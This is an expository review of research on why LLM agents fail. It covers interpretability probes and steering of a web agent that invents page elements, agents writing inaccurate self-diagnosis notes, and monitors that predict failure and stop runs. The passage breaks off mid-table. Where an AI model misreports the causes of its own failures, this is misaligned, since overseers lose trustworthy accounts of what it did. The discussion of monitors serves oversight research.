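Most of the tools described so far come from separate studies of different models and errors. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies several of them to one error, in which a web agent tries to use a page element that isn't available. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

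The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, and works on live websites. At each step, its prompt contains the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model writes one sentence of reasoning and then is supposed to copy an action from the list in JSON. In 300 runs of up to ten steps each, the agent produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them did not match anything on the list.

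### What the log shows

One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The agent tried to type the car's name into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The action was well formed, and many shopping sites have such a box, but the list for this page did not include one. Clicking the "Shop" link at the top would have been a valid action.

A program can catch every error of this kind by comparing the action with the list before the browser carries it out. A person reading the log can also guess that the agent expected a search box because similar sites have one. Activations are useful here only if they explain the error better than that guess does, or help predict or prevent it.

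The label covers copying errors as well as invented buttons. If an agent picks a real element but drops a bracket while copying it, the resulting action isn't on the list either. Aghzal and colleagues describe invented elements such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find" as the most common pattern but don't report how often it occurs.

### The logit lens

A model normally turns its activations into word predictions only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion at an earlier layer:

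p = softmax( W · norm(h) )

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that gives every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In one example, GPT-2 must complete a word that begins with "aut". An early guess is "autoreceptor", which changes to "autoregressive" in later layers. The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. This isn't guaranteed, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the readings are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models.

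Aghzal and colleagues used the lens just before the agent wrote the element's name. When the agent invented an element, the readings from layers 21 to 27 settled on generic labels such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". At layer 24, the top word was often the Chinese for "search", and the English word appeared only in later layers. For valid actions, the readings settled on the correct words for the page. The researchers conclude that the model had formed a general idea of the action it wanted without tying it to the page.

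The Chinese word supports this, because it suggests that the model represented the idea of searching before it chose the English label. The rest of the result adds little to what the log shows. Layer 27 is the last layer (numbering starts at 0), and *U-Space* (2026) cites a finding that a model's final layers mostly encode the token it is about to produce, so those layers have to converge on "Search" if the agent writes "Search" next. The agent has also already written its sentence of reasoning, where it may have decided to search.

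The same source describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers usually transform an activation. It works best between the first third of the network and the final layers, which in this model means from about layer 9 to layer 20. Using it at the end of the prompt would better test when the idea of searching first appears. But information that a lens can decode need not affect the model's prediction, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so Aghzal and colleagues also altered the computation.

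### Altering layers and heads

Earlier work had traced some hallucinations to MLPs whose contributions outweighed those of the attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues looked for a similar cause by disturbing one component at a time while the agent was producing valid actions. They multiplied one layer's MLP output by ten, or added random noise to one attention head's output.

Changing most components had little effect. Some changes made the agent produce invalid names, but these looked nothing like its usual errors. For example, amplifying the MLP in layer 15 tenfold turned one element's name into "VAR-" and a long string of digits. The researchers take this as a sign that no single component is responsible for the error. However, a tenfold increase is so far from normal operation that it could produce gibberish even if the layer contributes to ordinary errors.

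They then tried 44 combinations of changes. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 47 of 528 errors (8.9%) and spoiled 14 of 591 valid actions (2.4%). At those rates, the agent's overall error rate would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Tripling the heads in both layers 22 and 27, without changing the MLPs, fixed 5.9% of the errors but spoiled 27.6% of the valid actions.

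### Patching the prompt

To find out which part of the text mattered, Aghzal and colleagues took cases in which the agent began an element's name with "Search". They added noise to the model's activations for one part of the text, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time and measured how much the probability of "Search" recovered.

| Text corrupted | Probability of "Search" afterwards | Largest recovery |
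|---|---|---|
| Start of the code that identifies the element | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 |

The action list clearly influences the error. The task description has almost no effect at this point, perhaps because the agent has already put what it needs into its sentence of reasoning. The comparison is uneven, though, because the list is much longer than a task description, so noise in the list damages more text.

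Restoring the residual stream at layer 27, apparently at the position where the model predicts the name, gave the recovery of 0.360. That vector determines the prediction, so restoring it would bring back "Search" no matter where in the network the important processing took place. The figure therefore measures the total effect of the list, but doesn't show where in the model the cause lies.

It also doesn't show which property of the list matters. In a factual-recall experiment, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, but an action list has no equally obvious part to replace. The source of the agent's information also varies from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same name earlier in the run, so it could recover the name from its history when the list was corrupted.

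The researchers also tried to make matched prompts by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen and rerunning the step. The agent then named something that wasn't on the list in 38% of cases, and otherwise chose another valid action. When the runs continued, the two runs in a pair chose the same action at the next step in only 28% of pairs, and they soon reached different pages. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that such pairs are unsuitable for patching.

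This objection is fair for later steps but less so for the first, where the two prompts differ by a single deleted entry. In 38% of these pairs, one output is valid and the other is not. Such pairs are close to the controlled comparison that patching requires, although researchers would have to align the positions after the deletion.

The deletion test is also the study's most direct experiment on the cause, and it needs only text. It suggests that the agent may invent an element when the one it wants is missing. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also reran the step with the full list, to see how often the agent makes the error anyway, and removed the element from the page description too, so that the agent couldn't copy the deleted action from there. They could also add a search box to the CarMax list and see whether the agent chooses it.

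### A probe before the first word

To predict the error, Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the code that identifies the element, and the start of the element's name. They trained on 1,433 actions and tested on 356 from other runs. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, the probe at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.80. The probes at the two later points did better.

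An AUROC of 0.80 supports the claim that the risk of an error is predictable before the model begins to write. The researchers interpret it as evidence that the model has already committed to the error by then, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. The text of the prompt may contain the same clues as the activations, such as a page with few useful elements or recent failed attempts to use an invented one. The study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the text, so it doesn't show how much the activations add beyond the text.

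The later probes have the same problem. Just before the agent identifies the element, the signal is already strong at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. The probe may be detecting something as simple as whether the agent has just written "TYPE" or "CLICK".

### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the probe's direction affects the output, the researchers added it to the activations:

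v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖,  h ← h + αv

Here w contains the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of each activation in the training data, and α sets the strength. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors fixed, followed by the percentage of valid actions spoiled.

| Strength | End of prompt, layer 18 | Start of element code, layer 17 | Start of element name, layer 18 |
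|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 43.9 / 0.0 | 14.6 / 4.6 |
| α = 20 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 46.3 / 10.1 |
| α = 40 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 46.3 / 19.4 |
| α = 60 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 48.8 / 30.2 | 12.2 / 57.4 |

The best setting fixed 85.4% of the errors and spoiled 7.0% of the valid actions. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, its error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. This result is the study's strongest evidence that something in the activations influences the error. Steering may work much better than altering components because the residual stream sums the outputs of the heads and MLPs, so one added vector can offset small contributions from many of them at once.

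The test was small, however. The percentages correspond to 35 of 41 errors and 9 of 129 valid actions, so the 95% interval for the share of errors fixed is roughly 72% to 93%. The researchers also tried 30 combinations of point, layer and strength, so the best result probably overstates somewhat how well the method works.

An error counted as fixed if the new action was on the list, even if it did nothing for the task. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes a simpler way to get listed actions, in which the agent sees a numbered list and outputs only the number of its choice. The agent can still choose a useless element, but it can't invent one, and a program can reject any number that isn't on the list. A fair test of steering would compare it with the numbered list by how many tasks the agent completes using each.

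### When the format changes

Aghzal and colleagues repeated the tasks with the actions in a numbered markdown list instead of JSON. They kept the element names the same but required the agent to reply in the new format. The probes became much less accurate. The original steering vector fixed 18 of the 31 errors (58.1%) but still spoiled 7.0% of the valid actions.

The drop of 27 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The direction seems to reflect both the error and the format of the prompt. A developer who relied on the direction would have to retest it, and perhaps retrain the probe, after every change to the prompt template.

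A pretrained sparse autoencoder did not help explain the error. The researchers compared its features at layer 27 between invented and valid actions, and the ten that differed most mainly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for things agents do, such as tracking a goal or choosing a tool.

The choice of layer could also be responsible. They used layer 27 because it gave the largest recovery in the patching experiment, but layer 27 is the last layer, where the largest recovery is expected. Layers 17 and 18, where the probe and steering worked best, would have been a fairer test.

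### Errors in one output and errors over a run

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes surface-level from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure is a mistake in one output, such as a missing bracket in a copied action. A trajectory-level failure comes from what the agent decided to do, and it can develop over many steps that each look reasonable. In one example, an agent has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN but searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia.

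A misspelled column name would be a surface-level failure. The shop agent's plan to count orders by order date is a trajectory-level failure, because every later action correctly carries out the wrong plan.

Aghzal and colleagues argue that current tools work better on surface-level failures, where researchers know which tokens are wrong and can look for the components that produced them. They class invented page elements as trajectory-level failures because the agent follows a sensible strategy that doesn't fit the page. Their experiments don't establish that classification. A program can detect the error in one output, a probe can often predict it from one prompt, and steering during one step usually removes it. To show that the error builds up over several steps, they would need evidence that earlier steps make it more likely. They acknowledge that some failures fall between the two categories,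 and the later version of the study drops the distinction.

### Three assumptions that agents can break

The earlier version also lists three assumptions behind successful work on simple tasks, such as choosing the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

| Assumption | In the simple task | With a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Localised: a few positions and components produce the behaviour | The verb depends on "keys" | The choice can depend on the page, the list, the history and the reasoning |
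| Stationary: researchers can compare cases that differ in only one way | They can replace "keys" with "key" | Each action changes the next prompt, and an error may begin several steps before it appears |
| Closed system: the model alone determines the outcome | The rest of the world doesn't matter | The same action may fail after the website changes |

The web study provides the most evidence against the first assumption. No component or combination the researchers tried explained many of the errors, and the relevant part of the prompt varied. Yet steering can correct a behaviour with one intervention even if many components produce it.

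The second assumption matters less for a single step, because the recorded tokens fix everything the model received. It becomes a problem when researchers patch activations between two runs that have diverged. Replay avoids this problem because it compares success rates and doesn't need matching steps.

This example doesn't test the third assumption, because errors are identified by checking actions against the list in the prompt. The later version omits the assumption, but it still matters in practice for live websites, which researchers usually can't restore to an earlier state.

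### Whether other approaches would be enough

Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents require new interpretability methods. One objection they discuss is that existing causal methods will work on agents if researchers apply them more carefully. They reply that such methods give only partial answers when many components share responsibility. But several of their experiments could clearly be improved, for example by choosing a better layer or using the matched prompts that went unused. They also note that they studied one model on one type of task and used only some of the available tools. Their evidence therefore shows that these experiments didn't explain the error, but it doesn't show that existing methods can't. Qian and colleagues can already trace an action to earlier parts of a run by changing the text, although this doesn't explain the computation inside the model.

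Aghzal and colleagues argue against relying on behaviour alone, because it shows when an agent fails but not why it fails internally, and because evaluations may miss rare failures. This is a good reason to continue research on internal activations, but a weak argument for using today's tools on this error. Checking the named button against the list of page elements catches even rare cases, while a probe needs many labelled errors for training. Karvonen and colleagues also found in the CHIVE test that tools for reading activations didn't help capable models predict the causes of behaviour. Internal signals would be more valuable for errors that no simple rule can detect, such as choosing a listed element that leads the agent away from its goal.

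The study did not compare steering with training the agent to copy from the list, so it can't show which would prevent more errors or cause fewer side effects. This leaves unanswered the remaining objection that better training data will fix agent failures without any need to understand them. Aghzal and colleagues reasonably warn that training can have hidden side effects, citing work in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations. They also suggest that interpretability could help researchers target training at the components responsible, but their own search did not find a small set of components to target.

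## Checking the notes an agent writes about its own failures

Many agents diagnose their own failures in a reflection note, which the software adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The note can be wrong even though the model that failed wrote it. An agent can also succeed with a wrong note or ignore a correct one, so a developer should check separately whether the diagnosis is correct, whether the agent acts on it, and whether it describes what happened inside the model when the error occurred.

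### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method. One model attempts the task, and an evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. If the attempt failed, a model reads the log and the verdict and writes a note about the failure. The software then resets the environment and starts the task again with the note in the prompt. It keeps only the latest one to three notes and never changes the model's weights.

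In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents with notes on their failures eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. But the notes' usefulness depended on good feedback. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% with neither notes nor tests of its own code, 60% with tests alone, 52% with notes alone and 68% with both. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't helpful.

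One ALFWorld run shows how a wrong diagnosis can precede a success. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up a mug from desk 1, which also has a lamp, then goes to desk 2, which has none. There it writes that it has found a lamp and tries twice to switch it on. In its note, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also mentions that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

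The agent took the mug first in both the failed and the successful attempts, so the order probably wasn't the problem. The agent failed because it tried to use a lamp at the wrong desk. If the note helped, it probably did so by recording where the lamp was. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless repeat the note's explanation in their account of the run.

### Notes about the wrong task

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of such notes. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for it in existing Reflexion logs from gpt-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. The agent had failed at least once, and so written a note, in 50 of the 134 ALFWorld environments. To find the cases where it was stuck, they measured how often its notes repeated themselves:

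repetition rate = (notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note) ÷ (number of notes − 1)

Two notes count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of text similarity. The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts in the 16 environments where the repetition rate was 0.5 or higher, and 1.5 in the others. Part of this link comes from how repetition is measured, since each new note in a long series has more earlier notes to resemble.

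None of the 121 notes from the 16 stuck environments named the object the task was about. In one environment, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent had received the correct task from the software at the start of every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then used a program to list evidence of failure from the log, namely repeated actions and actions that got the response "Nothing happens". The model received this list and the task description before it wrote its note. Now 86% of the notes named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 environments within ten attempts, compared with 2 without notes. Naming the right object is a low standard for a diagnosis, especially when the prompt includes the task description.

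They also ran ordinary Reflexion with gpt-4o-mini, a newer model that is now old too. It named the right object in all 142 notes but solved only 2 of the 16 environments, and its average repetition rate was still 0.53. In one environment, its notes were numbered plans, and it submitted lines of planning text as actions for nine attempts in a row. The wrong-object notes may therefore be specific to the older model, but the newer one still wrote repetitive notes that didn't help.

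The counts of solved environments are hard to interpret. For the original runs, the study lists between 2 and 14 attempts needed per environment, yet it counts none of the 16 as solved. If those runs succeeded, the agent solved 12 environments within ten attempts despite its false notes, which is better than in any later condition. The study also doesn't report how often notes named the right object in the other 34 environments. That figure would show whether wrong-object notes are specific to stuck runs, and could reveal a mistake in matching notes to tasks.

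### When a correct diagnosis helps

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, using 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task. Two AI annotators marked where each important failure occurred and what caused it, and a human expert settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B then had to say whether an episode contained a failure, find the steps involved and explain the error. Both correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94% to 95% of the time, but they got all three answers right on fewer than 30% of episodes.

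The researchers tested whether a correct diagnosis helps by giving agents a failed episode to learn from. They then placed each agent in another episode, just before a similar failure would occur, and recorded whether it avoided the mistake. The table covers errors confined to a single step.

| What the model got right about the earlier failure | Avoided the mistake | Avoided it in all other cases |
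|---|---|---|
| Noticed it | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Noticed and located it | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Noticed, located and correctly diagnosed it | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The middle row includes the cases in the bottom row. Subtracting them leaves 382 cases in which the model found the right steps but gave the wrong diagnosis, and the agent avoided the mistake in only about 21% of these. Huang and colleagues suggest that knowing where a failure happened doesn't help an agent avoid it unless the agent also knows the right cause, and may even mislead it.

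These are correlations, and some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. The benchmark also graded answers to separate questions, not the notes that the agents stored, and it supplied the correct steps before asking for a diagnosis. Reflexion itself had little effect on the avoidance rate. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the rate by 0.5 to 6.7 percentage points on five kinds of task and lowered it by 4.1 points on the sixth, compared with an agent that had no memory.

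### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Sometimes an agent fails without making a reasoning error. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, created 256 simulated jobs, each with two interchangeable tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from the log. A fresh session of the same model then saw both tools' full records, the result of the last run and one stored item, and chose a tool for the next run.

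| Stored item | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Lesson written from the chance failure | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success with the same tool | 0.4% |

All three groups knew that the better tool had just failed, so the difference came from the lesson. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record had no information on whether failures were independent and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Without that statement, switching tools is less clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could mean the tool is currently broken.

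Of the 11 recent models in the study, six showed a clear effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The effect was small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. It also depended on the instructions for writing the lesson. The standard instruction after a failure is to give ways to recover, which implies that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%.

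### Whether the agent acts on a note

Nakayashiki swaps one lesson for another, which is a good way to test whether stored text affects behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to change what an agent sees of its past: repair an error, attribute the text to someone else, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. They warn that a repaired history may no longer match an environment that the original error changed. Reflexion largely avoids this problem because it resets the environment before each attempt. A researcher can rerun the retry with different notes and compare success rates without restoring a state from the middle of a run.

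When Dixit and colleagues deleted the notes before every attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 stuck environments on its first attempt. Those two had taken 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. This suggests that the notes had hindered the agent there. But deleting them also shortens the prompt, which could explain the improvement, and two environments are very little evidence.

A much larger study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that stored lessons often had little effect. It tested four memory systems on nine benchmarks. All four stored short lessons drawn from past runs, and some also stored full logs of successful runs. Damaging the logs usually lowered success substantially. Corrupting the lessons, replacing them with irrelevant ones or filling their space with meaningless characters usually made little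 difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success, but replacing their content hardly mattered. The agent may have benefited from having some text in that position, regardless of its content.

This is compatible with Nakayashiki's result. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action, whereas the lessons in the tool experiment named a tool just before the model had to choose one. Zhao's team also measured success over whole tasks, so a lesson could have changed individual actions without changing the outcome. To find out whether the shop agent used its note, a researcher should therefore first check which date it queries.

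When a stored lesson is specific, an agent may follow it even where it doesn't apply. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that stored a lesson telling it to answer "N/A" if no code repository had enough stars. On three related tasks where suitable repositories existed, the agent answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version of the software wrote a lesson telling the agent to sort the repositories and check their star counts, and the agent succeeded every time. The researchers changed two things about how the software wrote lessons, so they can't tell which one improved the lesson.

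An agent can follow a stored lesson even when its own reasoning contradicts it. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new question mentioned Tuesday but asked for the total without doubling. The agent recognised that the answer was 61 and still gave 122. To test the effect of timing, *The Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes showing a memory only at the start, only later or throughout, and checking whether it changes an action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful one.

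### Whose claim it appears to be

The way the software presents a note can affect whether the model challenges it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning. They then asked the model to check its work, in some conditions after repeating the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. The table shows how often four models explicitly rejected the claim, with 30 mathematics problems per model.

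| Where the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 17% | 0% | 40% | 53% |
| Also as a user message | 43% | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| Also as a tool result | 43% | 3% | 87% | 90% |
| Also as a stored memory | 70% | 87% | 83% | 93% |

Across nine models and three kinds of problem, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate in 10 of 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, since repeating the claim as more of Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised its rate only from 17% to 23%. Putting the claim in plain brackets or tags raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, compared with 70% when the claim was labeled as a stored memory.

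Relabelling the claim as a memory usually didn't improve the models' final answers. Qwen2.5-72B answered 77% of the problems correctly without the relabelling, often by silently recalculating, and 80% with it. Llama's figure fell from 70% to 57%, though this could be due to chance. The experiment used only problems on which the model had not corrected the claim unprompted, so the rates don't apply to errors in general. Reasoning models had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time in a small test, even when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning.

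For reflection notes, this suggests presenting the note as a stored record and asking the model to check it against the log. What the prompt tells the model to do with the note matters as much as how it labels the note. In another test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from memory in 3% of cases by default, but in 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true. A prompt that tells an agent to follow the lessons from its past attempts could have a similar effect.

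### What activations have shown about stored text

The closest work using activations examines how agents use stored text. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models logs of earlier successful runs. For each model, they chose the five attention heads that attended most to the relevant part of the log just before a key decision. Disabling the heads that attended most removed most of the log's benefit, while disabling random heads had little effect.

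They then measured how much attention these heads paid to each part of the stored log before every action. These measurements distinguished three situations in failed runs: the agent attended to the right part but acted wrongly, missed it, or attended to irrelevant parts as well. One agent opened the microwave when it should have heated a mug. It had attended to the right passage, but its wording also suggested opening the microwave.

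A language model used these measurements to rewrite the stored log and kept a change only if it worked when the agent ran the task again. Success scores were 3.4 to 10.5 points higher than when a model rewrote the log from the text alone. The text-only version also skipped the second of the two model calls, so that call may account for some of the gain. A fairer control would keep the call but give it shuffled attention scores.

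Zhao and colleagues used a related method that combines attention weights with the output's sensitivity to those weights. By this measure, stored lessons had little influence in Qwen3-32B, and the text of the current run dominated in the later layers. This fits their finding that changing the lessons hardly affected success.

Both studies test whether an agent uses stored text. No published study appears to have checked an agent's stored diagnosis of its own failure against the model's activations at the step where it failed. Chen and colleagues tried to use final-layer activations to predict whether Qwen2.5-72B would reject a wrong claim, but their probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They had only 30 problems and averaged the activations over many tokens, so a more precise probe might do better.

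### A proposed test

A reflection note is a reconstruction from the log, even when the model that failed writes it. The CHIVE experiments found no sign that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, so we have little reason to assume that the model writing the note has special access to its earlier computation.

Suppose the shop agent explains its error in the note: "I copied the order date from the sample query." The following test would combine methods from earlier sections, though nobody has yet run it on such notes.

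| Step | What to do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stated cause | In the failed run, make the sample query use the shipping date, then resample the agent's query | Change an unrelated part of the tool description by the same amount |
| Compare activations | Copy activations from the run with the changed sample into the original run, and see whether the agent chooses the shipping date | Copy activations from the run with the unrelated change, at the same layer and position |
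| Probe for the stated cause | Train a probe on other failures where experiments have shown whether the agent copied a sample, then apply it just before the column name | Train a text classifier on the same cases, and a second probe for a rival cause, such as confusing the two dates |
| Suppress attention to the note | On the retry, stop all later tokens from attending to the note, and see whether the order date returns | Suppress a neutral passage of the same length, and separately replace the note with neutral text |

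The first three steps use the failed run and test whether the note's explanation is true. The note must not be in the prompt, or the probe could detect its wording. The researcher should also choose the layer and position in advance. Copying the activations at the last layer, just before the column name, would change the answer whatever caused the error. This problem also affected the web-agent study.

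Suppressing attention to the note tests only whether the agent uses it on the retry. If the agent goes back to the order date, the note probably influenced its choice, but the note's explanation could still be wrong, as in the mug example. If the agent still chooses the shipping date, it may have ignored the note, or it may have been likely to choose that date anyway. Running the retry many times without the note would help separate these possibilities.

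The procedure should also be tested on failures with known causes. A researcher could add a misleading sample query to some runs, keep the failures that disappear when the sample is removed, and pair each with one true note and one plausible false note. The procedure is useful only if it accepts most of the true notes and rejects most of the false ones. A text judge should assess the same notes to show whether the activations add anything.

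When an agent's note blames a passage in the prompt for its error, a researcher can usually check the note just by changing that passage and resampling. Activations could add more when the agent writes "I assumed that ordered and shipped meant the same thing", because there is no passage to remove. The researcher would then need a probe for that assumption, and evidence that steering along the probe's direction changes which date the agent queries.

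## Predicting and correcting errors while the agent runs

A developer can also look for errors during a run, using a program called a monitor that estimates how likely the run is to fail. The monitor may read the agent's activations or only the text so far. The table orders the possible responses to a high estimate by how much they intervene in the model's work.

| Response | What it changes | What the monitor must be able to tell | Cost of a false alarm |
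|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a person | Nothing in the run | Which runs deserve a look | The person's time, and less attention to the next alarm |
| Stop the run, and perhaps restart it | The agent loses its work so far | Whether this attempt is worse than a fresh one would be | A run that would have succeeded |
| Ask the model to re-check | The text the model works from | When an error has occurred, and preferably where | Longer output, and sometimes a correct step abandoned |
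| Steer the activations | The computation itself | When to steer and in which direction, which requires the weights | A correct action spoiled, with nothing in the log to explain it |

Whether a monitor is useful depends on how its warnings are used. Suppose the shop agent nearly always fails on questions about refunds. A monitor that recognises such questions can flag the answers for a person to check, using only the question. But if the software responds to the flag by stopping and restarting the agent, the second attempt will probably fail too. Restarting makes sense only if the monitor can distinguish a bad attempt from the agent's usual attempts at the same question.

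### Stopping runs early

Ruan and colleagues used activations recomputed from logs to avoid wasting tokens on runs that will fail. Their agents ran on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. In TextCraft, the agent must craft an item, often by making several other items first. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that fits a request. After each of the first six rounds of action and response, a separate linear probe predicts from the agent's activations whether the run will fail.

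In TextCraft, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after one round. In WebShop, it needed more rounds. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, and for Llama it stayed near chance for the first two rounds. A classifier that used simple features of the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around round three or four, when over a third of the runs had already ended.

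This comparison is weaker evidence against text-based prediction than it appears. The classifier used five features: the average log probability of the action's tokens, the same average for earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier rounds with error messages. The two features about earlier rounds are empty in the first round, and none of the five uses the wording of the task, whereas the probe's activations reflect everything the model has read. A classifier that read the task description would have been a fairer comparison.

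### How the thresholds are set

The costly mistake is to stop a run that would have succeeded. A developer therefore starts by choosing what share of successful runs to spare, such as 90%. A successful run may have to pass six checks, and the errors can add up. Two checks that each spare 98% of successful runs spare 98% together if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues handle this with a search:

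1. They score every run with probes trained on other tasks. They then use 20% of the tasks to set thresholds, 20% to choose between settings and 60% for the final test.
2. They give each check a budget, which is the share of successful runs it must spare, between 85% and 100%. For each budget, they find the lowest threshold at which they can be 95% confident that the check meets it.
3. They try all 46,656 combinations of budgets for the six checks and keep those that spare at least two percentage points more than the overall target.
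4. From these, they choose the combination that saves the most tokens. If no combination qualifies, the system never stops a run.

Step 2 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If a threshold spares k of n successful runs, the lower bound is the survival rate at which k or more survivors would turn up only 5% of the time. With 100 successful runs and a budget of 90%, the threshold has to spare at least 96 of them. If it spares all n, the bound is

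0.05^(1/n)

so even a check that never stops anything needs 59 successful runs to support a budget of 95%, and 299 to support 99%.

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks.

| Environment and model | Six checks, 90% target | Best single check, 90% target | Six checks, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
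| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

On average, the share of successful runs spared was within 2.4 percentage points of the target, but individual splits varied more. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, up to 4 of 20 splits fell below the target. The scores in the table combine the probe with the behavioural features, but the probe did equally well alone. At the 95% target, it saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while the behavioural features alone saved 9.9%.

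Training the probes also uses tokens. If a developer had to collect 800 runs to train them, the system would take about 1,330 further runs to save as many tokens as those runs used at a saving of 60.2%, or about 3,240 at 24.7%, not counting the overhead of monitoring. By design, the method does very little when successful runs are scarce. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and the system saved 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target.

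### Hard tasks and failing runs

A high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor can recognise a failing run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain why with two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second only once. A predictor that never looks at a run could give every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, and it would still get a high AUROC across the 20 runs.

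Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the failed run has the higher risk, with ties counting as half.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranking | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Correct | 81 |
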